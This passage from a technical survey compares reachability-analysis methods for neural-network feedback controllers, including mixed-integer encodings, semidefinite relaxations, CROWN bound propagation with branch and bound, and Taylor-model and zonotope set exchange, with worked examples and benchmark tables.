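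For the two-neuron controller, κ(x) + x is always 0, but the first linear program only gives an upper bound of 0.5. Fixing the binary variable of one neuron lowers the bound to 0 in both cases, so the solver never has to split on the other neuron. In the worst case, the solver still has to check 2ᴺ cases for N undecided neurons, as with exact star sets.

The tool must compute l and u for every neuron in advance. Loose values do not change the final answer, but they make the first linear program less informative. Widening [−1, 2] to [−10, 20] multiplies the triangle's area by 100, and the solver may have to split many more times.

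### Alternating local and global search

Solving a single mixed-integer program to optimality can take a long time. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the work by combining it with a fast local search. To find an upper bound within a tolerance δ, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick an input from the input set.
2. Compute the network's gradient there, and the region of inputs that activate the same neurons. The network is linear in this region, so a linear program finds the best input in it. Repeat from the new input until the output stops improving.
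3. Ask a mixed-integer solver whether any input gives an output at least δ higher. If there is one, return to step 2 from that input. If there is none, the current output plus δ is a proven upper bound.

For example, two ReLU neurons can compute |x|, whose maximum on [−1, 2] is 2. A local search that starts at x = −0.5 moves to x = −1 and stops with an output of 1. With δ = 0.1, the global step searches for an input with an output of at least 1.1 and might find x = 1.5. The local search then moves to x = 2. No input gives an output of 2.1 or more, so the algorithm returns 2.1.

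The algorithm always terminates because each successful global step raises the output by at least δ. The global steps are also easier than full optimization, since the solver can stop at the first input that meets the threshold.

Dutta and colleagues implemented the algorithm in Sherlock, which their group later used to bound the errors of fitted polynomials. Sherlock consistently handled random networks of up to 250 neurons if the connections were sparse, but only up to 100 if they were dense. It also handled some networks with as many as 1,500 neurons, so the number of neurons doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to analyze.

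### Template polyhedra

A single maximization bounds the next state in one direction. To enclose the whole set, the tool chooses several directions c₁, …, cₘ, called a template, and computes

dᵢ = max cᵢ·F(x) over all x in the current set,

where F maps a state to the next one, including the controller. The new enclosure consists of all states with cᵢ·x ≤ dᵢ for every i. Each direction requires one program per control period. Using both directions along each axis gives a box, which takes 2n programs for n state variables.

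The template determines how much wrapping occurs. For the rotating square from the first section, adding the four diagonal directions to the box prevents any growth, because four of the eight directions match the square's sides after each 45-degree turn. For turns of 30 degrees, an exact template needs 12 directions.

Users often cannot tell in advance which directions will give tight bounds. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) derives them from the loop itself. If the rows of a matrix C hold the current directions and a layer computes Wx + b, the new directions are the rows of CW†, where W† is the pseudoinverse of W. If W is invertible, W† is the ordinary inverse, and the new directions fit the transformed set exactly. Otherwise the rule is a heuristic, but a poor choice of directions can only loosen the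 bounds, because the programs compute valid limits for any directions.

Entesari and Fazlyab's method applies to linear plants with ReLU controllers. It uses the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) to carry the state through the controller's layers, so the closed loop becomes a single ReLU network. Chaining copies of this network represents several control periods. The method bounds the chained network over the initial box, which is easier to split than a general polytope, and uses DeepPoly's bounds instead of a mixed-integer solver.

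### Piecewise linear bounds for a nonlinear plant

A mixed-integer linear program cannot contain a term such as sin x₃. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki et al., 2021) therefore replaces the nonlinear parts of the plant with piecewise linear bounds. It first breaks the dynamics into sums and functions of one variable. For sin(x² + y − log z), it introduces new variables for x², log z, the expression inside the sine and the sine itself. It rewrites products as xy = exp(log x + log y), after shifting the variables so that both logarithms are defined.

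OVERT then bounds each one-variable function. Where the function is convex, line segments between points on its graph lie above it and tangents lie below it. Where it is concave, the tangents lie above and the segments below. OVERT places the points to minimize the area between the bound and the function. For the upper bound of x² on [−1, 2], the best points are evenly spaced, and using three segments instead of one reduces the maximum gap from 2.25 to 0.25.

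More segments require more binary variables, but Sidrane and colleagues found that the solver's running time depended far more on the network's binary variables than on these, so they could use enough segments to keep the relative error below 2%. To guard against rounding errors, OVERT moves each piecewise linear bound slightly outward. It also uses the solver's proven bound on the optimum instead of the best solution found, because that solution could lie just inside the true range.

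The method works in discrete time, and the test plants use forward Euler steps, so its proofs do not cover the continuous plants.

### Restarting or encoding several steps

Once the plant and the controller are both piecewise linear, the tool can analyze one step at a time or several steps together. In the concrete approach, it computes a box for the next state and starts a new program from that box. The programs stay small, but each box discards the relationships between state variables. In the symbolic approach, one program contains copies of the plant and controller for k steps, and only the first state has to lie in a given box. The program keeps the intermediate states as variables, which preserves their relationships.

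For the rotating square, a symbolic program for eight steps returns the original square, while eight concrete steps return a set with 256 times its area. With a controller in the loop, however, k steps can need k times as many binary variables as one step. A network with 75 undecided neurons then needs 750 binary variables for ten steps, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

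Even the symbolic approach needs boxes for the intermediate steps, because OVERT's piecewise linear bounds hold only over the range for which it computed them. Sidrane and colleagues compute these ranges with one-step programs. Every five to twenty steps, they solve a symbolic program and continue from its result. On a pendulum with a 100-neuron controller, computing one-step boxes for 25 steps took less than four minutes, but the boxes were too loose to prove safety. Adding symbolic programs at steps 10, 20 and 25 proved safety in just under 12 minutes. On cruise control, the symbolic programs tightened the sets only modestly.

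If the user needs only a yes-or-no answer, the tool can skip the final box. It adds the unsafe set to the constraints and checks whether any solution exists. If there is none, the system is safe at that step. A solution may be spurious, because the bounds on the plant allow motions that the plant cannot make, so the tool has to test it by simulation. For TORA with a 300-neuron controller, checking feasibility instead of computing the box reduced the time for 15 steps from more than 18 hours to less than nine minutes. The difference was much smaller on the other plants. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that wide layers make the optimization version especially slow.

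With explicit sets, users can answer questions they did not pose in advance. In a test on a car that had to reach a goal within ten steps, none of the computed sets touched the goal, which proves that every trajectory misses it. This is unsurprising, since the car starts about ten meters away at 1.5 meters per second and ten steps cover only two seconds.

Sidrane and colleagues also ran NNV on the pendulum with a smaller controller and on TORA with 75 neurons. OVERT proved both properties, in 99 and 232 seconds. NNV's enclosure was too loose to prove the pendulum property, and on TORA it exceeded the 12-hour limit, having reached nearly two million sets by step 8. This is weak evidence about star sets, because Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for these discrete-time plants to NNV themselves, and they state that they used the approximate star method, which does not split sets at undecided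 neurons.

### OvertPoly

OVERT adds constraints for every operation in the plant's equations, and these accumulate over several steps. OvertPoly, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, instead bounds each state variable's update as a whole. It places a grid over the variables the update depends on and computes a lower and an upper bound at every grid point. It then divides the grid into simplices (triangles if there are two variables) and interpolates the bounds linearly within each one. The region between the lower and upper surfaces is a polyhedral enclosure of the update function.

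To build the bounds, OvertPoly starts from OVERT's bounds for one-variable functions and combines them. For a sum, it adds the bounds at each grid point. For a product, it can apply interval arithmetic to each grid cell, but this is loose. A tighter option is the McCormick envelope, which bounds xy by four linear inequalities. For x and y in [0, 1], they are

xy ≥ 0, xy ≥ x + y − 1, xy ≤ x, xy ≤ y.

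At x = y = 0.5, the envelope allows values between 0 and 0.5, whereas interval arithmetic over the whole cell allows values between 0 and 1. In a five-step test on the unicycle, the envelope reduced the volume of the final set by 56% and increased the running time from 20 to 24 seconds.

In the mixed-integer program, binary variables select the simplex that contains the current state. OvertPoly also leaves out constraints that cannot affect the variable it is bounding. For the cruise-control plant, where each update depends on only two or three state variables, this cut the running time from 186 to 12 seconds.

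Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERT and a discrete-time version of CORA. The volumes are those of the final sets.

| Plant | OvertPoly: time (s), volume | OVERT: time (s), volume | CORA: time (s), volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.1, 0.0527 | 0.7, 0.0524 | 0.7, 1.84 |
| Cruise control | 12, 0.0134 | 111, 0.0132 | 4.8, 684,000 |
| TORA | 562, 0.67 | 984, 0.64 | Not verified, 603 |
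| Unicycle | 3,941, 0.000016 | 16,348, 0.000010 | Crashed |

OvertPoly was much faster than OVERT on cruise control and the unicycle, and its sets were at most 60% larger. The comparison with CORA is less informative, because CORA's failures here may come from the discrete-time version or its settings. CORA's developers had verified the continuous-time versions of TORA and the unicycle within seconds. Akinwande and colleagues used the least precise settings that sufficed to verify a property, which also helps explain the enormous volume on cruise control.

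OvertPoly's loss of precision matters more over many symbolic steps. On an attitude-control problem, OvertPoly completed a 20-step program within three hours, while OVERT exceeded that time by the third step. But without a time limit, OVERT's reachable set at step 20 was several orders of magnitude smaller than OvertPoly's.

### Quadratic constraints and Reach-SDP

Semidefinite programs need no binary variables. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, describe a ReLU neuron with input z and output y by three conditions:

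y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The conditions therefore define ReLU exactly for inputs of any size.

To prove a bound, the tool multiplies each condition by a number, called a multiplier, and adds the results. The multipliers of inequalities must not be negative, while the multiplier of an equation can have either sign. For a neuron with z in [−1, 2], the input range is equivalent to (z + 1)(2 − z) ≥ 0. Multipliers of 1/3 for this condition and −1/2 for the equation prove that y ≤ 2, because

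y − 2 + ⅓(z + 1)(2 − z) − ½y(y − z) = −½(y − z/2 − 1)² − (5/24)(z − 2)².

This identity holds for all real numbers y and z, and its right side is never positive. For a ReLU neuron with an input in the given range, the second term on the left is at least 0 and the third is 0. Therefore, y − 2 cannot be positive.

The method for a whole control loop works in the same way. The tool collects the state, all neuron outputs and the constant 1 in a vector ξ, and writes every condition as ξᵀMξ for some symmetric matrix M. It then looks for multipliers that satisfy

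M_in + M_net + M_out ⪯ 0,

where the first matrix combines the conditions on the current set, the second combines those on the neurons, and the third expresses by how much the next state exceeds the proposed enclosure. The symbol ⪯ 0 means that ξᵀMξ is at most 0 for every vector ξ. For a vector that comes from an actual state, the first two terms are at least 0, so the third must be at most 0, and the next state lies in the enclosure. Finding the multipliers and the smallest enclosure of this kind is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle without splitting into cases.

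Hu and colleagues use this method for linear plants and can enclose the next state in a polytope or an ellipsoid. The user has to choose the directions of a polytope's faces, as with other templates, whereas the solver computes the center, orientation and size of an ellipsoid, which makes ellipsoids more practical in high dimensions. They account for actuator limits by adding two ReLU layers that clip the control input to its allowed range. Their two examples are a double integrator (a mass whose acceleration is the control input) and a quadrotor whose network imitates a predictive controller.

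The matrices have one row for each state variable and each neuron, plus a few more, so they would have 109 rows for the cruise-control network. Hu and colleagues can also add conditions that link pairs of neurons. Since the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, the outputs of two neurons differ by no more than their inputs do. Linking all pairs of 100 neurons adds 4,950 multipliers. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the network, but still too fast for large networks to be practical. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) replaced the semidefinite program with looser linear bounds and, by splitting the input set, obtained sets ten times as tight in half the time.

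Zhang and Xu object that relaxations such as Reach-SDP cannot compute exact reachable sets. The neuron conditions are exact, so the error must arise later. There may be no multipliers that prove a true bound, and a polytope or ellipsoid cannot match a nonconvex reachable set. Reach-SDP also starts each control period from the previous enclosure, so the error carries over.

### Quadratic constraints for a limited range

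For smooth activation functions, the usual quadratic constraints are not exact. A common one for y = tanh(z) is y(z − y) ≥ 0, which keeps y between 0 and z. It holds for every input but is loose when z has a small range. On [−1, 1], |tanh(z)| is at least 0.76|z|, so the tighter constraint (y − 0.76z)(z − y) ≥ 0 also holds, and the region it allows on that range has about a quarter of the area.

Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, find such constraints automatically. They sample points on and off the function's graph, then fit a quadratic q(z, y) that is positive at the points on the graph and negative at the others. They find the six coefficients of q by solving a convex quadratic program.

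As with Sherlock's fitted polynomials, the fit needs a separate proof, which must show that q is never negative on the graph. For a polynomial relation, the graph is defined by polynomials that are nonnegative on it, and the proof consists of writing q as a sum of squares plus products of these polynomials with other sums of squares. Since tanh is not a polynomial, the method first encloses it in a band around a polynomial and proves that q is nonnegative on the whole band. If the proof succeeds, the constraint q ≥ 0 can go into the semidefinite program with its own multiplier. More constraints can tighten the result, but they also make the program larger.

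The ReLU conditions are already exact, so new quadratic conditions on a single neuron cannot improve them. Khalife and colleagues instead tighten the bounds on each ReLU neuron's input and output and add conditions that link neurons. They report tighter results for both kinds of activation function. Their formulation covers a single pass through a network, so analyzing a control loop would also require the plant's constraints.

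### Where these methods work and where they stall

Mixed-integer methods work best when a ReLU controller has few undecided neurons and the plant is linear or mildly nonlinear. The solver can then optimize over the plant and controller together and find the exact extremes of the piecewise linear model. Semidefinite programs suit linear plants with small networks, particularly when an ellipsoid describes the reachable set precisely enough.

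The running time of a mixed-integer solver is hard to predict. When Akinwande and colleagues trained a new TORA controller with 300 neurons, as many as the original, OvertPoly's time fell from 562 to 2 seconds. Tightening the problem before solving it had a smaller effect. On the original controller, computing the neuron bounds with CROWN, a method that traces linear bounds backward through the network, reduced the number of undecided neurons from 126 to 53 but the running time by only 13%. Adding constraints to tighten the linear programs cut TORA's time from 520 to 305 seconds but raised the unicycle's from 1,949 to 2,285.

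OvertPoly does not support controllers with smooth activations, and OVERT has to replace each sigmoid or tanh with piecewise linear bounds, which adds several binary variables per neuron. Sidrane and colleagues obtained tight reachable sets for a tanh controller with only 25 neurons, but they do not expect the approach to scale as well as it does for ReLU.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) concludes that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks. Its new tool, CLIPPER, keeps OvertPoly's enclosures of the plant but replaces the mixed-integer solver with linear bound propagation and a specialized branch and bound that runs on GPUs.

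## Linear bound propagation with branch and bound

For a given box of inputs, linear bound propagation computes two linear functions, one that never exceeds the network's output and one that never falls below it. This requires no optimization solver. If the bounds are too loose, branch and bound splits the problem and bounds each part separately.

CROWN, the best-known version of linear bound propagation, dates from 2018. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply its successor, α,β-CROWN, to control problems. The verifier accepts any function built from operations for which it has linear bounds, so it can bound a network and a discrete-time plant together.

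### Two lines for each neuron

For an undecided ReLU neuron with input z in [l, u], CROWN bounds the output y by two lines:

- above by y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle used with star sets
- below by y ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

If the sign of z is fixed, both lines coincide with ReLU. For curved functions such as the sine, the lines are tangents and chords.

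CROWN then works backward from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. For an upper bound, replace each neuron by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative. For a lower bound, do the opposite.
3. Each line depends on the neuron's input, which is a weighted sum of the layer before. Substitute that sum and collect the terms.
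4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

In the running example, κ(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], so both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1. The first neuron has weight 1, so its upper line, (1 − x)/2, goes into the upper bound. The second has weight −1, so its lower line, αx, goes in with a minus sign. The result is

κ(x) ≤ (1 − x)/2 − αx = 0.5 − (0.5 + α)x.

If the lower bound uses the same slope, then κ(x) ≥ −0.5 − (0.5 + α)x by symmetry. The tool turns a linear bound into a number by setting each input to its worst endpoint, using the sign of the input's coefficient to choose the endpoint.

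CROWN collects terms before evaluating them, so contributions from the same input can cancel. Interval arithmetic misses these cancellations because it evaluates each layer separately. To bound each neuron's activation function with lines, CROWN first needs the range [l, u] of the neuron's input. The tightest simple way to compute these ranges is to run the same backward procedure for each neuron as if it were the output, starting with the first layer. The running time then grows with the square of the number of layers.

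### Choosing the slopes

Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN can adjust the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound and stop at any time without losing the guarantee. Akinwande and colleagues describe these bounds as competitive with those from linear programs.

The best slopes depend on which quantity is being bounded. The following table shows upper bounds on the control input and on the next state, x + 0.5κ(x), in the running example.

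| α | Bound on κ(x) | Largest value | Bound on the next state | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 − 0.5x | 1 | 0.25 + 0.75x | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 − x | 1.5 | 0.25 + 0.5x | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 − 1.5x | 2 | 0.25 + 0.25x | 0.5 |

With α = 0, CROWN finds the exact range of the controller but a set of next states twice as large as the true one. Setting α = 1 doubles the bound on the controller's range but makes the set of next states exact, and the enclosure then halves in every period, as the true set does. Tuning the slopes for the controller alone would therefore give the worst value of α for the loop. The star method's triangles also give the exact first step, but they require linear programs.

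A bound propagation pass takes about as long as computing a gradient and consists mostly of matrix multiplications. These operations are the same for every input box, so a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. This makes it practical to split the problem many times.

### Splitting inputs and neurons

The simplest split halves the longest side of the input box. Li and colleagues also describe a rule that multiplies the width of each side by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and splits the side with the largest product. This rule often works better than splitting the longest side. In the running example, one split at x = 0 fixes the sign of both neurons and makes the bounds exact.

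The tool can instead split an undecided neuron into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, but the backward calculation does not use the new condition and still covers the whole input box. β-CROWN corrects this by adding the condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0.

For example, suppose the first neuron's input, −x, is at least 0. Its output is then −x, and the lower bound on the controller becomes κ(x) ≥ −0.5 − 1.5x. Over the whole box, the minimum of this bound is −2, at x = 1, but that point violates the condition. Since −x ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting β·(−x) with β ≥ 0 leaves a valid lower bound. With β = 1.5 the x terms cancel, which proves κ(x) ≥ −0.5. The tool could have cut the input box at zero instead, but conditions on neurons in deeper layers rarely translate into limits on single inputs.

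### ReachLP for linear plants

ReachLP applies these bounds to a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) bound how far the next state can extend in a direction c. They compute CROWN's two linear functions for each control input, then use the upper one if increasing that input moves the state further in direction c and the lower one otherwise. Substituting the chosen functions into c·(Ax + Bu) gives a single linear function m·x + n of the current state.

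If the current set is a box with center x̄ and half-widths εᵢ, the maximum of this function is

m·x̄ + n + Σᵢ |mᵢ|εᵢ.

A polytope requires a linear program instead. On a double integrator, computing the sets for five control periods took 0.017 seconds with the formula and 0.229 seconds with linear programs. Bounded disturbances change only the constant n. Bounded sensor noise also widens the range of inputs over which CROWN has to bound the controller, so it can change m too.

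The comparison with Reach-SDP used this double integrator and a controller with two layers of five ReLU neurons. The error in the table is the area of the enclosure divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1.

| Method | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, passing on only the output range | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| ReachLP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| ReachLP, initial set in 16 parts | 0.263 | 34 |
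| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, initial set in 16 parts | 670 | 12 |

The first two rows use the same method to bound the network. Keeping the linear functions instead of the range reduced the error by a factor of about 400 and took no extra time. This is unusually direct evidence for function enclosures, because comparisons between different tools also reflect many other design choices.

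ReachLP was about 2,500 times as fast as Reach-SDP, but its bounds were nearly eight times as loose. When ReachLP split the initial set into 16 parts, its bounds were about six times as tight as those of unsplit Reach-SDP, and it was still 160 times as fast. Reach-SDP remained tighter when both methods split the initial set, but it took 670 seconds, which would be hard to justify for such a small system.

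Depth also affects the running times of the two methods differently. On a network with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and ReachLP took less than 0.75. ReachLP also computed enclosures for a model of a space station component with 270 state variables in about 25 seconds. ReachLP starts each period from a new box, which causes wrapping. Polytopes with more faces reduce this wrapping, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of faces.

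### Bounds from a Lipschitz constant

Branch and bound can also work with a much simpler bound. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) evaluates the next state only at the center of a box. If L is a Lipschitz constant for c·(Ax + Bκ(x)) and the box's diagonal has length D, the function's value anywhere in the box is at most LD/2 above its value at the center.

They compute L for the whole expression, so L accounts for cancellations between the state and the control input. In the running example, x + 0.5κ(x) equals 0.5x, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.5. With a center value of 0 and a diagonal of 2, this gives the exact bound of 0.5. Adding separate constants for x and 0.5κ(x) would give L = 1.5 and the same loose result as interval arithmetic.

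A semidefinite program computes the Lipschitz constant L once for each direction and control period, so each new box needs only one evaluation of the network. The algorithm keeps the largest value it has found so far and discards every box whose upper bound is below it. It splits the remaining boxes along their longest sides until their highest upper bound is within a chosen tolerance of that value. ReachNN also relies on a Lipschitz constant, but it samples a uniform grid instead of concentrating evaluations where the maximum might be.

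The method must terminate, because a box with a small enough diagonal always meets the tolerance. But halving the diagonal of an n-dimensional box produces 2ⁿ boxes, so Entesari and colleagues recommend the method for problems with few inputs and large initial sets. To reduce wrapping, they rotate each enclosure to match the main directions in which simulated states vary. The simulations determine only the orientation, so the guarantee does not depend on them.

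On a double integrator with a slightly larger controller, ReachLipBnB took 0.99 seconds for a tolerance of 0.1 and 1.52 seconds for 0.001. Training the controller to have a smaller Lipschitz constant reduced the number of splits at the finer tolerance from 8,800 to 2,900. In the same test, ReachLP with adaptive splitting took 0.89 seconds and Reach-SDP took 2.01 seconds. Everett and colleagues had measured 43 seconds for Reach-SDP on a smaller controller, so much of Reach-SDP's disadvantage in their comparison probably came from the implementation or the computer.

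### CROWN with Taylor models

For nonlinear plants, several tools use CROWN for the controller and a separate method for the plant. *CROWN-Reach*, developed at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, uses bound propagation for the controller and Flow*'s Taylor models for the plant. It refines the reachable set with branch and bound and includes a falsifier that samples trajectories. Akinwande and colleagues, who tested the tool, cite its code repository and a competition report but no separate paper.

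CROWN produces two linear functions, while a Taylor model has a single polynomial and a remainder. Converting the CROWN bounds to a Taylor model loses nothing if the two functions have the same slope. This is the case in the running example with α = 1, where the bounds become κ(x) ∈ −1.5x ± 0.5 and the next state is 0.25x₀ ± 0.25. If the slopes differ, the tool has to choose a common slope and widen the remainder to cover the difference.

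DiffReach, the tool from *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, requires CROWN to use the same slope for its lower and upper linear bounds. It also analyzes the controller without first enclosing the current state in a box. If the state's Taylor model is c + Az + I, DiffReach places a linear layer that computes c + Az + r in front of the network, with z and r as separate inputs. CROWN then bounds the control input as a linear function of z, the same variables that describe the state.

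The paper states that earlier combinations of Taylor models and CROWN-style bounds typically exchange only intervals, citing POLAR and CROWN-Reach. This description does not fit POLAR, which passes Taylor models through every layer of the controller.

On a neural network model of a plant, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as applying CROWN jointly to ten time steps. The joint bounds were slightly tighter because CROWN tracked dependencies through all ten steps. In another test, splitting an initial set into eight parts reduced the volume of the reachable set from 92 to 28, while the running time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. In continuous time, when the horizon was five times as long as in the main quadrotor test, 42% of the enclosures became infinitely large. Splitting reduced this share to 24%.

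### CROWN in an embedding system

The tool immrax encloses the state in a box, tracks the sides of the box with an embedding system, and uses CROWN to bound the controller's output. A linear bound helps because the embedding system needs the control input on only one side of the box at a time.

As an example, let the plant be ẋ = x + 2u, with the controller κ(x) = −x acting continuously and a current box of [−w, w]. If the tool uses only the controller's output range, it must allow u = w at the upper edge x = w, so the bound on the growth rate of w is 3w and the box expands rapidly. CROWN's upper function with α = 1 is 0.5w − 1.5x, which equals −w at x = w. The growth rate becomes w − 2w = −w, so the box shrinks as fast as the true set. If the controller holds its input between readings, the state changes while the input does not, and the x and 2u terms cancel less completely.

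With several state variables, the box still causes wrapping. Bounding additional combinations such as x₁ + x₂ turns the box into a polytope with some of the corners cut off. Users can also split the initial set and process the parts in parallel.

In DiffReach's test on a quadrotor, immrax was slightly faster but much less precise. Up to 95% of its enclosures became infinitely large, and the others were still much looser than DiffReach's even after immrax split each initial set into 64 parts. The quadrotor is a difficult case for a box method because its state variables strongly influence each other.

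### CLIPPER: one graph for the whole loop

CLIPPER, released in September 2026, applies bound propagation to the controller and the plant together. It represents a run of T steps as one computation graph, in which each state feeds both the controller and the plant equations, and their results combine into the next state, so it can trace a bound on the final state back through the steps to the initial state. It works in discrete time and accepts smooth activation functions as well as ReLU.

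To include a nonlinear plant, CLIPPER starts from OvertPoly's enclosures, which specify a lower and an upper value at each point of a grid and interpolate linearly between grid points. Bound propagation needs a single linear function on each side. CLIPPER chooses a slope for the upper function and raises the function until it lies on or above the upper values at all grid points. Because the interpolation is linear, the function then bounds the enclosure between grid points too. CLIPPER constructs the lower function the same way. Any slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can optimize the slope by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for neurons.

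For x² on [−1, 2] with grid points at −1, 0, 1 and 2, the upper values are 1, 0, 1 and 4, and each lower value is 0.25 less. With slope 1, the relaxed enclosure runs from x − 0.25 to x + 2, a height of 2.25. Splitting at x = 1 allows a different slope on each side, which reduces the height to 1.25 on [−1, 1] and 0.25 on [1, 2].

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER's enclosures with the usual alternative, which breaks an expression such as x₄ cos x₃ into a cosine and a product and bounds them separately. After 15 steps of the unicycle, the alternative's sets were 3.3 times smaller but took 88 seconds to compute, compared with 12 seconds for CLIPPER's. CLIPPER's enclosures are thus less precise but faster, and the tool relies on splitting to recover precision. The test allowed no splitting, so it does not show which approach is better for a given amount of time.

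By default, CLIPPER computes a box for each step from the previous box. If these boxes fail to prove the property, it traces linear bounds back across several steps, using the boxes as ranges for the neurons and the plant enclosures. It can then refine the bounds with two kinds of split:

- A state split divides the range of one state variable at any time step. It tightens every plant enclosure that depends on the variable and narrows the controller's input at that step.
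- A neuron split divides the input range of one neuron in one copy of the controller.

Splitting the state at the first step is the same as splitting the initial set. After a split at a later step, CLIPPER has to recompute the boxes for all following steps separately for each part. The split must also follow a grid line of the plant enclosure. If it falls between two lines, the tool enlarges each part to the nearest line, so the parts overlap slightly.

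To choose the next split, CLIPPER computes how strongly each state variable and neuron affects the final bound and picks the one with the largest effect. Akinwande and colleagues tested the benefit of later splits by limiting both versions to 96 parts.

| Benchmark | Initial set only: time (s), final volume | Any time step: time (s), final volume |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 86, 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 108, 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
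| Attitude control | 2,272, 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619, 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

Splitting at any step, rather than splitting only the initial set, had a modest advantage on these two systems. It reduced the volumes of the final sets by factors of 1.4 and 1.7, but these volumes are in four and six dimensions, so the sides of the boxes became only about 8% shorter on average. The runs also took 25% and 15% longer, and in that time the initial set could have been split into more parts instead.

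CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of the competition benchmarks. On the unicycle benchmark, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons were undecided in the first pass, and most of the error came from the plant. These benchmarks therefore do not test whether splitting states and neurons together is useful.

An emergency-braking system with a convolutional network that processes images should have been a better test. An earlier analysis had left 3,868 of 10,000 regions of the state space undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of them safe, partly with a simple bound on braking distance that requires no analysis of the network. It again made no neuron splits, and Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining 2,752 regions to need them.

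## Passing sets between controller and plant, and splitting them

CLIPPER bounds the controller and the plant in one computation graph, so it never passes a set from one analysis to the other. Most tools analyze the two separately and exchange sets at every control update. If the two analyses represent sets differently, each exchange also needs a conversion. How much dependency the tools preserve depends on what they exchange.

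### What the plant analysis receives

We can compare the kinds of exchange using the example from the first section, where the plant is x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u, x is in [−1, 1] and u is within 0.1 of −x.

If the tool passes on only the range of u, [−1.1, 1.1], it bounds the next state by ±1.55. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) describes passing on only the range as treating the controller as an adversary. If the tool passes on the linear function and its error, −x ± 0.1, it bounds the next state by ±0.55.

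With zonotopes, the difference depends on which factors the two sets share. Let x = α and u = −α + 0.1β. The pair (x, u) then has the generators (1, −1) and (0, 0.1). The plant step adds half of the second entry to the first, so the next state has the generators 0.5 and 0.05 and lies within ±0.55. An ordinary Cartesian product would combine every state with every input, so a new, independent factor would replace the α in u. The generators would be (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 0.1), and the next state would again lie within ±1.55. The method that Kochdumper and colleagues built into CORA avoids this by keeping the shared factors.

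The gap widens over several periods. The table shows the half-width of the enclosure for three kinds of exchange.

| Control periods | Range only | Function of the initial state, with an interval error | Shared factors, including those of earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 2.375 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 3.613 | 0.363 | 0.213 |
| 4 | 5.469 | 0.469 | 0.156 |

In the middle column, the enclosure first shrinks and then grows, because the errors accumulate as the remainders of Taylor models do.

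### JuliaReach's conversions

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the controller. In general, neither converts exactly to the other. A Taylor model can be curved, and a zonotope can have more generators than a Taylor model has variables. Schilling and colleagues therefore use structured zonotopes, which in n dimensions have n arbitrary generators and n generators along the axes. Each control period has five steps:

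1. Convert the state's Taylor model to a structured zonotope. The linear terms become generators without error. The tool encloses the nonlinear terms in a box and adds the remainder to it, so the zonotope loses the curvature.
2. Propagate the zonotope through the network. The weighted sums are exact, and the activation functions add error.
3. Reduce the output to a structured zonotope, which usually adds error.
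4. Convert the result to a Taylor model. This is exact, because the arbitrary generators become linear terms and the box becomes the remainder.
5. Combine it with the state's original Taylor model and compute the plant's motion for one period.

Schilling and colleagues give an example in two dimensions:

p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²
p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂².

Each square ranges over [0, 1], so each quadratic term lies in 0.3 ± 0.3. The zonotope has the center (2.0, 1.5), the generators (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8) from the linear terms, and a box with half-widths of 0.3. Converting it back gives 2.0 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ ± 0.3 and 1.5 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ ± 0.3. This conversion back is exact, but it doesn't recover the quadratic terms.

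This loss affects only the input to the network analysis. The plant analysis in step 5 continues from the original Taylor model, which still has its quadratic terms and the links between state variables. Boxing the state at every update would discard those links and cause wrapping.

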